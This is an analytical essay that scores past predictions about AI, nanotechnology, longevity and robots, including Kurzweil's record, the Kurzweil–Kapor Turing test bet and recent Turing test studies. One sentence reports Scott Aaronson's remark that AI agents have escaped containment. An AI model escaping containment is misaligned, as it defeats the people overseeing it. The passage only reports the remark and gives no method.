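The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public record of any prominent sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic".

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which is easier to get right than an exact date. In 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, has already marked this as correct, since Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026. The prediction would also be correct if the taxis arrived in 2060. Only an early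 arrival can make such a forecast fail, so a high score shows that Brooks was rarely too pessimistic but doesn't measure how close his dates were.

He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that appears to work but relies on hidden human help, such as the staff who advise Waymo's cars remotely. This category is reasonable when companies have promised full automation, but it lets the grader deny that a prediction failed. To his credit, Brooks stopped excluding cars with remote helpers from the taxi forecast.

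Brooks also predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The forecast was right, but it specified almost nothing about what AI would be able to do. His record is therefore good evidence of how slowly machines spread through streets and homes, but it is weak evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics and programming, where other forecasters made their largest errors.

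Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, scores himself even higher. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who says every year that AGI won't arrive will be right until the year it does, so a long run of successes is little evidence of when it will arrive. Marcus was wrong on a bolder question, AI's advance in mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

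Some sceptics replace each test with a harder one after AI passes it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues said they would worry once AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium problems. In September, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that both had happened, and criticised people who deny ever having doubted that they would.

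That criticism does not apply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, who fixed their test in advance. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They asked whether AI would do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied the chances of ten necessary steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

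0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first two factors are inventing the algorithms and finding a way for AI to learn faster than people. The next three are running AI cheaply enough, building good robots, and producing enough chips and electricity. The last five are avoiding serious delays from regulation, caution urged by AI itself, wars, pandemics and depressions. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent.

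Progress since 2023 mostly concerns the first two factors, and setting both to 1 would raise the total only to 1.7 percent. The lowest factor, 0.16 for running costs, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. If AI can do without most of that computation, this factor is much too low, but setting it alone to 1 would still raise the total only to 2.5 percent.

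The larger weakness is that slightly cautious estimates at each step multiply into a much lower final probability. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent, while ten at 80 percent give 11. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the danger and say they allowed for each success making the next more likely. But they doubted that AI would greatly speed up hardware progress. If it does, several of their later probabilities should rise together. No one can score the forecast before 2043 unless the AI it describes arrives sooner, and AI that surpasses people only at thinking would not make it wrong.

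### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low, as have forecasts of AI ability. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that it was already $100 billion a year in July. Both figures are annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The July figure is uncertain because AI companies count revenue in different ways. In October Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the widely published $70 billion, which had counted sales through partners in full. Adding the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September still brings the total to about $115 billion. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, but its figure would have to fall by more than a third to bring the total down to $90 billion. The superforecasters'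 forecast was therefore still too low, although the month in which revenue passed it is uncertain.

*AI 2027* also forecast too low a figure, $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026. Aschenbrenner projected a rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, which was too high if it refers to a single company and about right if it refers to OpenAI and Anthropic together. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

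Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and none has appeared. The $115 billion in revenue is consistent with this, since it is less than half a percent of annual US GDP. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports him, except on revenue.

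Early signs suggest that AI is being adopted faster than forecast. Most forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual share at 5.7 percent. It is too early to judge the panel's forecast for junior jobs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7 percent of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023.

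The good record on growth is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because an economy's growth rate usually changes little from year to year. Someone who had never heard of AI would have made much the same forecast. Growth will be harder to forecast if AI begins to replace workers in large numbers, because extending the old trend will then give the wrong answer.

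## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the dispute over his score

Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and graders have put his accuracy at anything from 7 to 94 percent. Most of the grading concerns one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The graders disagree mainly about what counts as one prediction, how literally to read it and how late it can come true and still count, and less about what has happened since.

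### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 would come true within a few years. Science journalist John Rennie's IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* puts the combined share at 94.4 percent.

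By October the count had risen to 147. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gave them these grades:

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 127 predictions, or 86 percent, the figure his admirers usually quote. "Essentially correct" means he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years. He defended this by arguing that the book made predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought such things were decades or centuries away. He also complained, fairly, that critics picked out the misses, since one had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones.

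Without the predictions that came true late, Kurzweil's score would still be 78 percent, so most of his high score comes from how he interpreted the predictions. He graded as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. His evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, although a computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He graded that essentially correct, partly because he counted each processing core in new devices' multi-core chips as a computer.

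### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, wanted a score from someone other than the forecaster. He began by randomly choosing ten of the 63 paragraphs in the book's chapter on 2009 and grading them himself. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and could not classify the other one.

He then divided the chapter into 172 statements, asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil*. The grades from nine volunteers were 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded more harshly, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Even if every undecided grade had counted as true, the first group's total would have reached only 54 percent. Armstrong concluded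 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 grades. Just over half of the grades were "false", 15 percent were "weakly false" and 10 percent were undecided. The other 24 percent were split evenly between "true" and "weakly true". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they graded false.

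These volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and many came from one internet forum. One reader suggested a control in which some graders would see each prediction and others would see its opposite. If people tend to accept vague statements, as they do with horoscopes, the percentages graded "true" in the two groups would add up to more than 100. Nobody ran the control, so Armstrong's results could be too generous as well as too harsh.

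The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score, 7 percent, in 2022. Luu graded a list of predictions from Wikipedia that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. Of the 59 predictions Luu could grade, four were correct. Including some borderline cases raises the score to seven out of 62, or 11 percent.

Luu required every part of a prediction to be true. Kurzweil had written that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Only neural networks were, so Luu marked the prediction false. This follows from the word "and", but it gives Kurzweil no credit for the neural network forecast, which was probably the most valuable in the chapter.

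Luu also objected to how people read Armstrong's results for 2019. The 12 percent marked "true" is a share of all the grades, not of the predictions. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle, so it also reduced the share of "false" results. Only 32 predictions (30 percent) came out as "false", compared with half of all the grades. The count of three is therefore no better a measure of Kurzweil's accuracy than the 12 percent.

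| Grader | Predictions graded | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 of 63 paragraphs for 2009 | 50% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | The same chapter | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, with various dates | 7% |

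### One prediction under several rules

Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing in 2009. Mice and other pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless instead. He graded this prediction as correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading and he had not written that the cables would already be gone.

A reader of Armstrong's first trial graded the devices one at a time. Adding the opening claim about cables gives six clauses:

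| Clause | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | True, as a trend |
| Microphones are wireless | True |
| Pointing devices are wireless | Mostly false |
| Printers are wireless | Mostly false |
| Keyboards are wireless | Mostly false |
| Displays are wireless | False |

Scored clause by clause, the prediction gets two out of six, or 33 percent. Another reader disputed even the clause about microphones, since most headsets for desktop computers still had a wire. If every clause must be true, the prediction scores zero. Luu marked it false on this basis, adding that cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. Armstrong judged the paragraph as a whole and called it weakly true, which counts as true in any tally that uses only true and false.

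Allowing a few extra years makes little difference here. Armstrong already accepted anything that happened by the end of 2011, and the prediction still fell short of "true". Wireless mice, keyboards, printers and headsets are ordinary products in 2026, so five of the six clauses now hold, and the clause-by-clause score is 83 percent. But most desktop monitors still need a cable, so under the strict rule, which judges the prediction as a whole, it is still false 17 years after its date.

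### What moves the total

Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent are scores for different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded one chapter about 2009, while Luu graded a Wikipedia list that drew on several books and included many predictions for 2019. Armstrong's volunteers also scored the 2019 predictions lower. The Wikipedia list omitted a failed forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019 and a correct one from 1990 that a computer would soon beat the world chess champion, which happened in 1997.

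Even with the same list of predictions, the score depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first statement was false and the second was true, so they score 50 percent if graded as two predictions and zero if graded as one. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had taken part in the grading thought the statement about local roads was only trivially true. A forecaster can bring a score as close to 100 percent as he likes by adding enough such statements.

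Suppose each clause in a forecast has a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. A grader who counts clauses will give the forecaster about 70 percent. A grader who counts three-clause paragraphs, and requires all three clauses to be true, will give about 34 percent. With six clauses per paragraph, the score falls to about 12 percent. However, clauses are seldom independent. Kurzweil made many separate predictions about virtual reality for 2019, and they failed together when virtual reality did not become part of daily life, so grading them separately counted one error many times.

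Vague wording affects Kurzweil's score more than the late arrival of predicted technologies. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by pointing out that some military units used them and that he had never said they would be common. He also defended a claim that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", though Rennie found they were still a niche product. Another commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a technology common once a company was selling it, regardless of its price or how few people had it.

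Rennie's main complaint in IEEE Spectrum was that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the surroundings. Read literally, the prediction was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already coming true when he made it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

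Rennie added that the clearest successes were often unoriginal. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and services, but by 1987 people in France were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. The French government had begun giving the terminals free to telephone customers in 1981. The objection is partly fair, but Armstrong refused to mark predictions down for being obvious, because almost any correct prediction looks obvious afterwards. In 1990 only about two million people in the world had internet access, and high costs and technical difficulties had kept online services from succeeding widely in the United States.

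Attaching probabilities to Kurzweil's predictions would have settled much of this argument. Suppose he had given every statement about 2009 a 90 percent chance, and 42 percent had come true. His average Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.47, nearly twice the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering "50 percent" every time. If he had given every statement a 42 percent chance, his score would have been 0.24. The same hits and misses can come from a badly overconfident forecaster or a well-calibrated one. Probabilities would also have shown which predictions he considered safe, such as the one about local roads, and which he considered bold.

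A score of 42 percent is not necessarily bad. A detailed prediction can be false in many more ways than it can be true, so someone guessing would be right far less than half the time. Kurzweil's score should be compared with what other informed people would have predicted in 1999, but nobody collected their predictions. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions for 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's. Luu was less impressed, because the predictions on the Wikipedia list that came true tended to be dull ones, such as the continued spread of hearing implants, which could be made without a theory of accelerating progress.

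### Late or wrong

The 2019 predictions that failed fall into two groups when checked again in December 2026. Some have partly come true since, and others look no closer:

| Prediction for 2019 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most computing power goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | Late for neural networks, wrong for genetic algorithms |
| Most enquiries and business transactions involve a simulated person | Partly true, though chatbots mostly use text and have no face |
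| Speech and gestures replace the keyboard | Not true, though speech is much more usable |
| People routinely see virtual reality through glasses or contact lenses | Not true; headsets and smart glasses remain secondary to phones |
| Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a prevalent form of computer circuit | Wrong; chips are still silicon |
| Computers no longer use rotating disks | Not true; data centres still depend on them |
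| Paper books are almost obsolete | Wrong; people still buy them in large numbers |

Kurzweil did best on software and wireless access. A commenter who revisited *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while many of his software predictions had recently come true. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this progress.

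Kurzweil did badly where success depended on people's habits. He predicted that most lessons and meetings would be online by 2019. Schools and businesses could have made the change well before then, but they didn't want to. Both predictions came true in 2020 because of the covid pandemic. A grader who allowed one year's grace would have to count them as correct, even though the change had nothing to do with accelerating technology.

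Some of Kurzweil's defenders argue that he is right about the future but about ten years early. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Under either theory, his predictions for 2009 should have come true by 2019, so they can't show which theory is better. His predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 under the first theory and by 2039 under the second. One of Armstrong's readers gave the first theory a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent, leaving 60 percent for neither.

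If Kurzweil's dates are ten years early, the world of 2026 should resemble the one he predicted for 2016. If things take twice as long as he expected, it should resemble the one he predicted for 2012. Under either theory, his 2019 predictions need not be true yet, and the delays in neural networks and conversational software fit both. His predictions of nanotube circuits and the end of paper books are better evidence against him, because the world is hardly moving towards either. No single correction to his dates will therefore make the list a good forecast.

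How much a late prediction matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know whether a technology is possible can overlook a few years. But Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that he had taken up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard a prediction that comes true several years late is at least partly a failure. Rennie pointed out that a company relying on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or telephone translation would have released its products far too soon.

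### The dates still open: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's main predictions are that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come by 2045. He has kept the 2029 date since the 1990s, whereas I. J. Good moved his own date later as the years passed. Many forecasters thought 2029 was absurdly early when Kurzweil chose it. As of 2026, some specialists expect AGI before 2029, but the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is about two decades after it.

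If AGI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date but less for his reasoning. He expected researchers to copy the brain's design rather than train networks on data. Luu observed that a strict grader would mark down predictions that came true in a different way than the forecaster described. That seems too harsh for a date predicted so far in advance, but being wrong about the method would make the success weaker evidence for his later dates.

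Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is much harder to score, because he defines it as a period that permanently transforms human life, which could describe almost anything. But *The Singularity Is Near* also gives a calculation for the date. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by then, roughly his estimate of the capacity of all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars on such computers each year, it would add a billion times that capacity annually.

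Hardware is far behind this schedule. A card costing about $1,000 in 1999 dollars reached 10^14 operations a second in 2025 at 32-bit precision, so the speed available at that price would have to rise a trillionfold by 2045. That would take about 40 doublings, or one every six months, but the doubling time since 1997 has been about 20 months. Even the card's highest speed, reached by using 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros, would have to double every seven months. Machines could still transform the world by 2045 with far less computing power than Kurzweil's figure, so his date could turn out right even if the calculation behind it is wrong.

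### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the Long Now Foundation's record of the wager, the $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

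The two men agreed on unusually demanding rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human, and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
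- Its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is necessary because a judge can call all four candidates human. Both the computer and the people may invent life stories. A committee of three settles the remaining details. Each side has one member, and those two choose the third.

The outcome of the bet could depend on how many trials the computer must pass. Each session has at least three, but the rules do not make clear whether the computer must pass one or all of them. With three independent trials and a 30 percent chance of passing each, a computer would have a 66 percent chance of passing at least one but only a 3 percent chance of passing all three.

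AI has already passed much shorter tests. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was human. Across two groups of participants, they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 percent, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

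GPT-4.5's instructions told it to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, wrote very short replies and didn't know much. Without this persona it did not reliably pass. *Who are you?* (2026) also stresses how much such results depend on the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that how easily a model can adopt a persona is part of its ability. That is a good answer for the bet, whose rules allow invented histories, but a persona with little to say is harder to keep up for two hours.

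The five minutes also covered both conversations, so interrogators had about two and a half minutes with each witness. Kapor's judges will have 48 times as long. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one of 37 interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. That model dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

Temtsin and colleagues also describe a repeat of the five-minute experiment with 15-minute games. It used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators took GPT-5, with a persona, for the human in 59 percent of the games, which is still a pass but by a smaller margin. Because both the game length and the model changed, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop.

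A computer could also lose the bet by appearing too capable. Only 12 percent of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, and one of the best signs that a witness was human was not knowing something. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that Turing's game was implicitly meant to reveal reasoning, abstraction and adaptability, which short chats hardly test. Two-hour interviews would test these better, but they would still reward imitation. The bet therefore cannot settle whether AGI has arrived, because an AI good enough to do most intellectual work might fail by seeming unlike a person, and one that fooled the judges might still be unable to do that work.

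The bet is still open in December 2026, with three years left. In 2014 Kurzweil rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of such dubious claims. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) give him an 85 percent chance of winning under the agreed rules.

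In a film Kurzweil was making in 2010, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argued that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's doubts implied a wait of centuries. A four-year error would be small for a forecast made 27 years ahead, but Kurzweil would still lose, because this time he had agreed to the deadline and the judges in advance.

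## Predictions about nanotechnology, long life and robots

Singularity writers predicted large changes in the physical world, including machines that build things molecule by molecule, medicine that outpaces ageing, and robots that do the housework. Most of the early deadlines have passed, and almost none of the predictions came true. Many did not depend on superhuman AI, so its absence doesn't explain why they failed.

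### Molecular assemblers

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986, made the "assembler" famous. This programmable machine, far smaller than a cell, would build objects by putting molecules into place one at a time. Drexler pointed out that ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins from instructions stored in RNA. He proposed that biochemists start by designing proteins that fold into chosen shapes, use them as parts of tiny robot arms, and use the arms to build better machines. Eventually, machines small enough to enter living cells would repair them and reverse ageing.

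Drexler gave few firm dates. He thought early cell repair machines would probably come "within several decades" and warned that any date was a guess. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast* (2022) puts his forecast for assemblers at 30 years from 1986, or 2016.

He was more specific in 1993. Elon University's archive of old predictions about the internet quotes him as expecting devices to shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. The fastest computer of mid-1993 performed about 60 billion operations a second. The RTX 5090 graphics card of 2025 is too big for a pocket and has the computing power of fewer than 2,000 such computers.

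Nobody has built an assembler, a general-purpose machine that can be programmed to put molecules in chosen places. Drexler's first step toward one, designing proteins, did work, though it took decades. In 1986 no program could predict how a long natural protein would fold. By 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and biochemists now design new ones by computer.

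In *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones considers three explanations for the delay. Drexler's supporters blame a conservative scientific establishment. Jones finds this unconvincing, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and because the quarrel was mostly American and didn't constrain anyone in China. He thinks it more likely that the early proponents underestimated the practical difficulties. He listed six of these in 2005 and has seen little progress on them since.

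His most fundamental objection is that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. Drexler wanted to apply mechanical engineering to molecules, but inside a cell heat constantly jostles every part, surfaces stick together, and water is so viscous at that scale that nothing coasts. Cells use these conditions by letting parts assemble themselves and change shape. The laboratory methods that have worked, such as building structures out of DNA, also borrow from biology.

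Bayesian Investor instead blames a lack of organisation, arguing that assemblers needed something like the Manhattan Project and that private investors would not pay for ten or twenty years of research whose profits they couldn't keep. Jones's explanation has more evidence, because the DNA methods advanced on ordinary research budgets. But the question isn't settled, because nobody has funded an assembler programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

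Robin Hanson's simpler criticism, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, is that Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible but gave no argument that it would arrive suddenly. In terms of the formula, Drexler showed that the research could succeed but did not estimate W, the amount of research still to do.

### The *Extropy* forecasts

The Extropians were a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who met online in the 1990s, and *Extropy* was their magazine. In 1995 seven of them, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, these included indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids.

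Drexler's dates have been the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, minds copied into computers, frozen people brought back to life and a substantial part of the economy away from Earth. None of this has happened, and anyone who planned around his dates would have been badly misled. Whether these technologies are coming at all is still in dispute, so a defender can't assume that they will all arrive in the next thirty years, which would make Drexler wrong only by a factor of two.

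### Nanobots and longevity escape velocity

In an ordinary year, people use up a year of their remaining life expectancy and medical progress gives a little of it back. "Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which progress gives back more than a year for every year that passes. Kurzweil has dated it many times:

| Forecast made | Date for escape velocity | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 years |
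| 2006 | By 2021 | 15 years |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 years |
| 2024 | About 2030 | 6 years |
| 2026 | About 2032 | 6 years |

The 2001 and 2016 dates come from Luu, the 2006 date from Kurzweil's Scientific American essay *Reprogramming Biology*, and the 2024 date from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which Fortune excerpted. The latest date comes from Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026), which describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced.

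Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year every year. That was true up to 2016, when the date had moved 18 years in 15 years, but it has moved only three years in the ten since. However, the 2024 version of the claim is narrower and applies only to "the most diligent and informed people", so it can no longer be refuted with national statistics.

Kurzweil started from a wrong figure when he wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu gives the actual rate as 0.3 years worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest, who are the best guide to what new medicine can add. American life expectancy rose from about 77 years in 2001 to 78.4 in 2023, an average of 0.06 years per year. It would have to rise about 16 times as fast to reach escape velocity. American life expectancy fell in 2021,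 Kurzweil's second deadline, because of covid.

Drexler made similar forecasts. The Rake (2007) reports second-hand that he expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year annually by 2025. In 1986 he imagined a thirty-year-old reader and predicted that the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 would probably keep that reader alive into the 2040s or 2050s. The reader would now be seventy, and an average American of that age can expect to live about 15 more years, into the early 2040s. But Drexler's rejuvenating machines did not contribute to this, and part of it is a selection effect, because people who survive to seventy live longer on average than their birth cohort as a whole.

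Kurzweil expects medical nanobots to defeat ageing by the end of the 2030s. These robots would be small enough to travel through the blood and adjust its hormones, nutrients and oxygen. The nanorobot designer Robert Freitas was more hopeful. In an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Robert Freitas in Life Extension Magazine*, he described a plan to build molecules by pressing atoms into place with a fine tip, which might lead to medical nanorobots during the 2020s. Three years of the decade remain, and nobody has yet built even a simple working machine of this kind.

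The nearest thing in use to a medical nanorobot is the tiny fatty particle that carries messenger RNA into cells in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. It grew out of research on delivering cancer drugs, and Soft Machines classes it with cell biology rather than with Drexler's engineering. The particle delivers its load and falls apart, and it can't steer, sense damage or repair anything.

### Household robots

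Moravec expected robots to develop in roughly the order in which animals evolved. In *The Age of Robots*, he estimated that the rational thought AI had imitated was only about a millionth of the problem, and expected faster progress from machines that see and move. In a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he predicted that robots with the abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. Robots would match mice by about 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040.

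In 2010 households could readily buy a robot for only one of those four chores, vacuuming. General household robots are only now reaching the market, at least 15 years late. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid, and planned to have a human operator control it remotely for chores it had not learned.

Robots were delayed by problems with hands, touch and learning rather than by a lack of computing power. Moravec thought a lizard-like robot needed a few billion instructions a second. A fast desktop processor of 2010 ran about 150 billion, more than he had allowed for the mouse-like robot he expected ten years later. Language models could learn from existing text, but there was no similarly large record of what hands feel during tasks such as folding shirts. AI therefore proved famous theorems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen, the reverse of the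 order Moravec had predicted from evolution.

### Forecasts that depended on superhuman AI

The table sorts the main physical forecasts by whether they depended on superhuman AI, since those that did remain untested:

| Forecast | Deadline | Needed superhuman AI first? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: assemblers | About 2016 | No | Missed |
| Drexler: molecular-scale computers | About 2015 | No | Missed |
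| Kurzweil: escape velocity (2001 and 2006) | 2011, then 2021 | No | Missed twice |
| Kurzweil: full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | No | Missed |
| Moravec: robots for simple chores | 2010 | No | Missed, except vacuuming |
| Freitas: medical nanorobots | The 2020s | No | Open, but no prototype |
| Kurzweil: escape velocity (2026) | About 2032 | Relies on advanced AI | Open |
| Kurzweil: ageing largely overcome | End of the 2030s | Relies on advanced AI | Open |

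Drexler thought "automated engineering" would help advanced cell repair machines follow quickly after the early ones, but his forecast of the early ones didn't depend on it. Soft Machines notes that Kurzweil expected nanotechnology a few years before superhuman AI, which he predicted for 2029.

Kurzweil's reasons for expecting longer lives have changed. In 2001 he relied on genomics and drug design, and in 2006 on switching off genes, gene therapy and regrown tissue. He cited mice that lived almost 20 percent longer after researchers blocked a gene in their fat cells. By 2025, in a lecture covered by MIT News (2025), he expected the gains to come from AI. The failure of his earlier forecasts is weaker evidence against the newer one because the mechanism is different. It is still evidence about his judgment of dates, since he expected rapid gains each time.

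Jones doubts that AI would rescue molecular nanotechnology. He says smarter machines might help if politics had caused the delay, but it's not clear that they could if the whole approach was wrong. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a wrong approach is an intellectual mistake, and a superhuman researcher should be good at finding a better one. The result might look more like a cell than a factory, and graders would then have to decide whether it counted as Drexler's assembler.

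### How other technology forecasts have fared

Forecasters other than singularity writers also misjudged physical technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In Richard Albright's review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant 80 percent, about 80 should have come true. Open Philanthropy also reviewed the book and considered Albright's method reasonable enough that scoring the list again would add little.

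About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in all the other fields.

Military forecasts show a similar gap. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists then scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The averages were:

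| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | 0.50 |

The three information categories averaged 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The overall average was 0.76.

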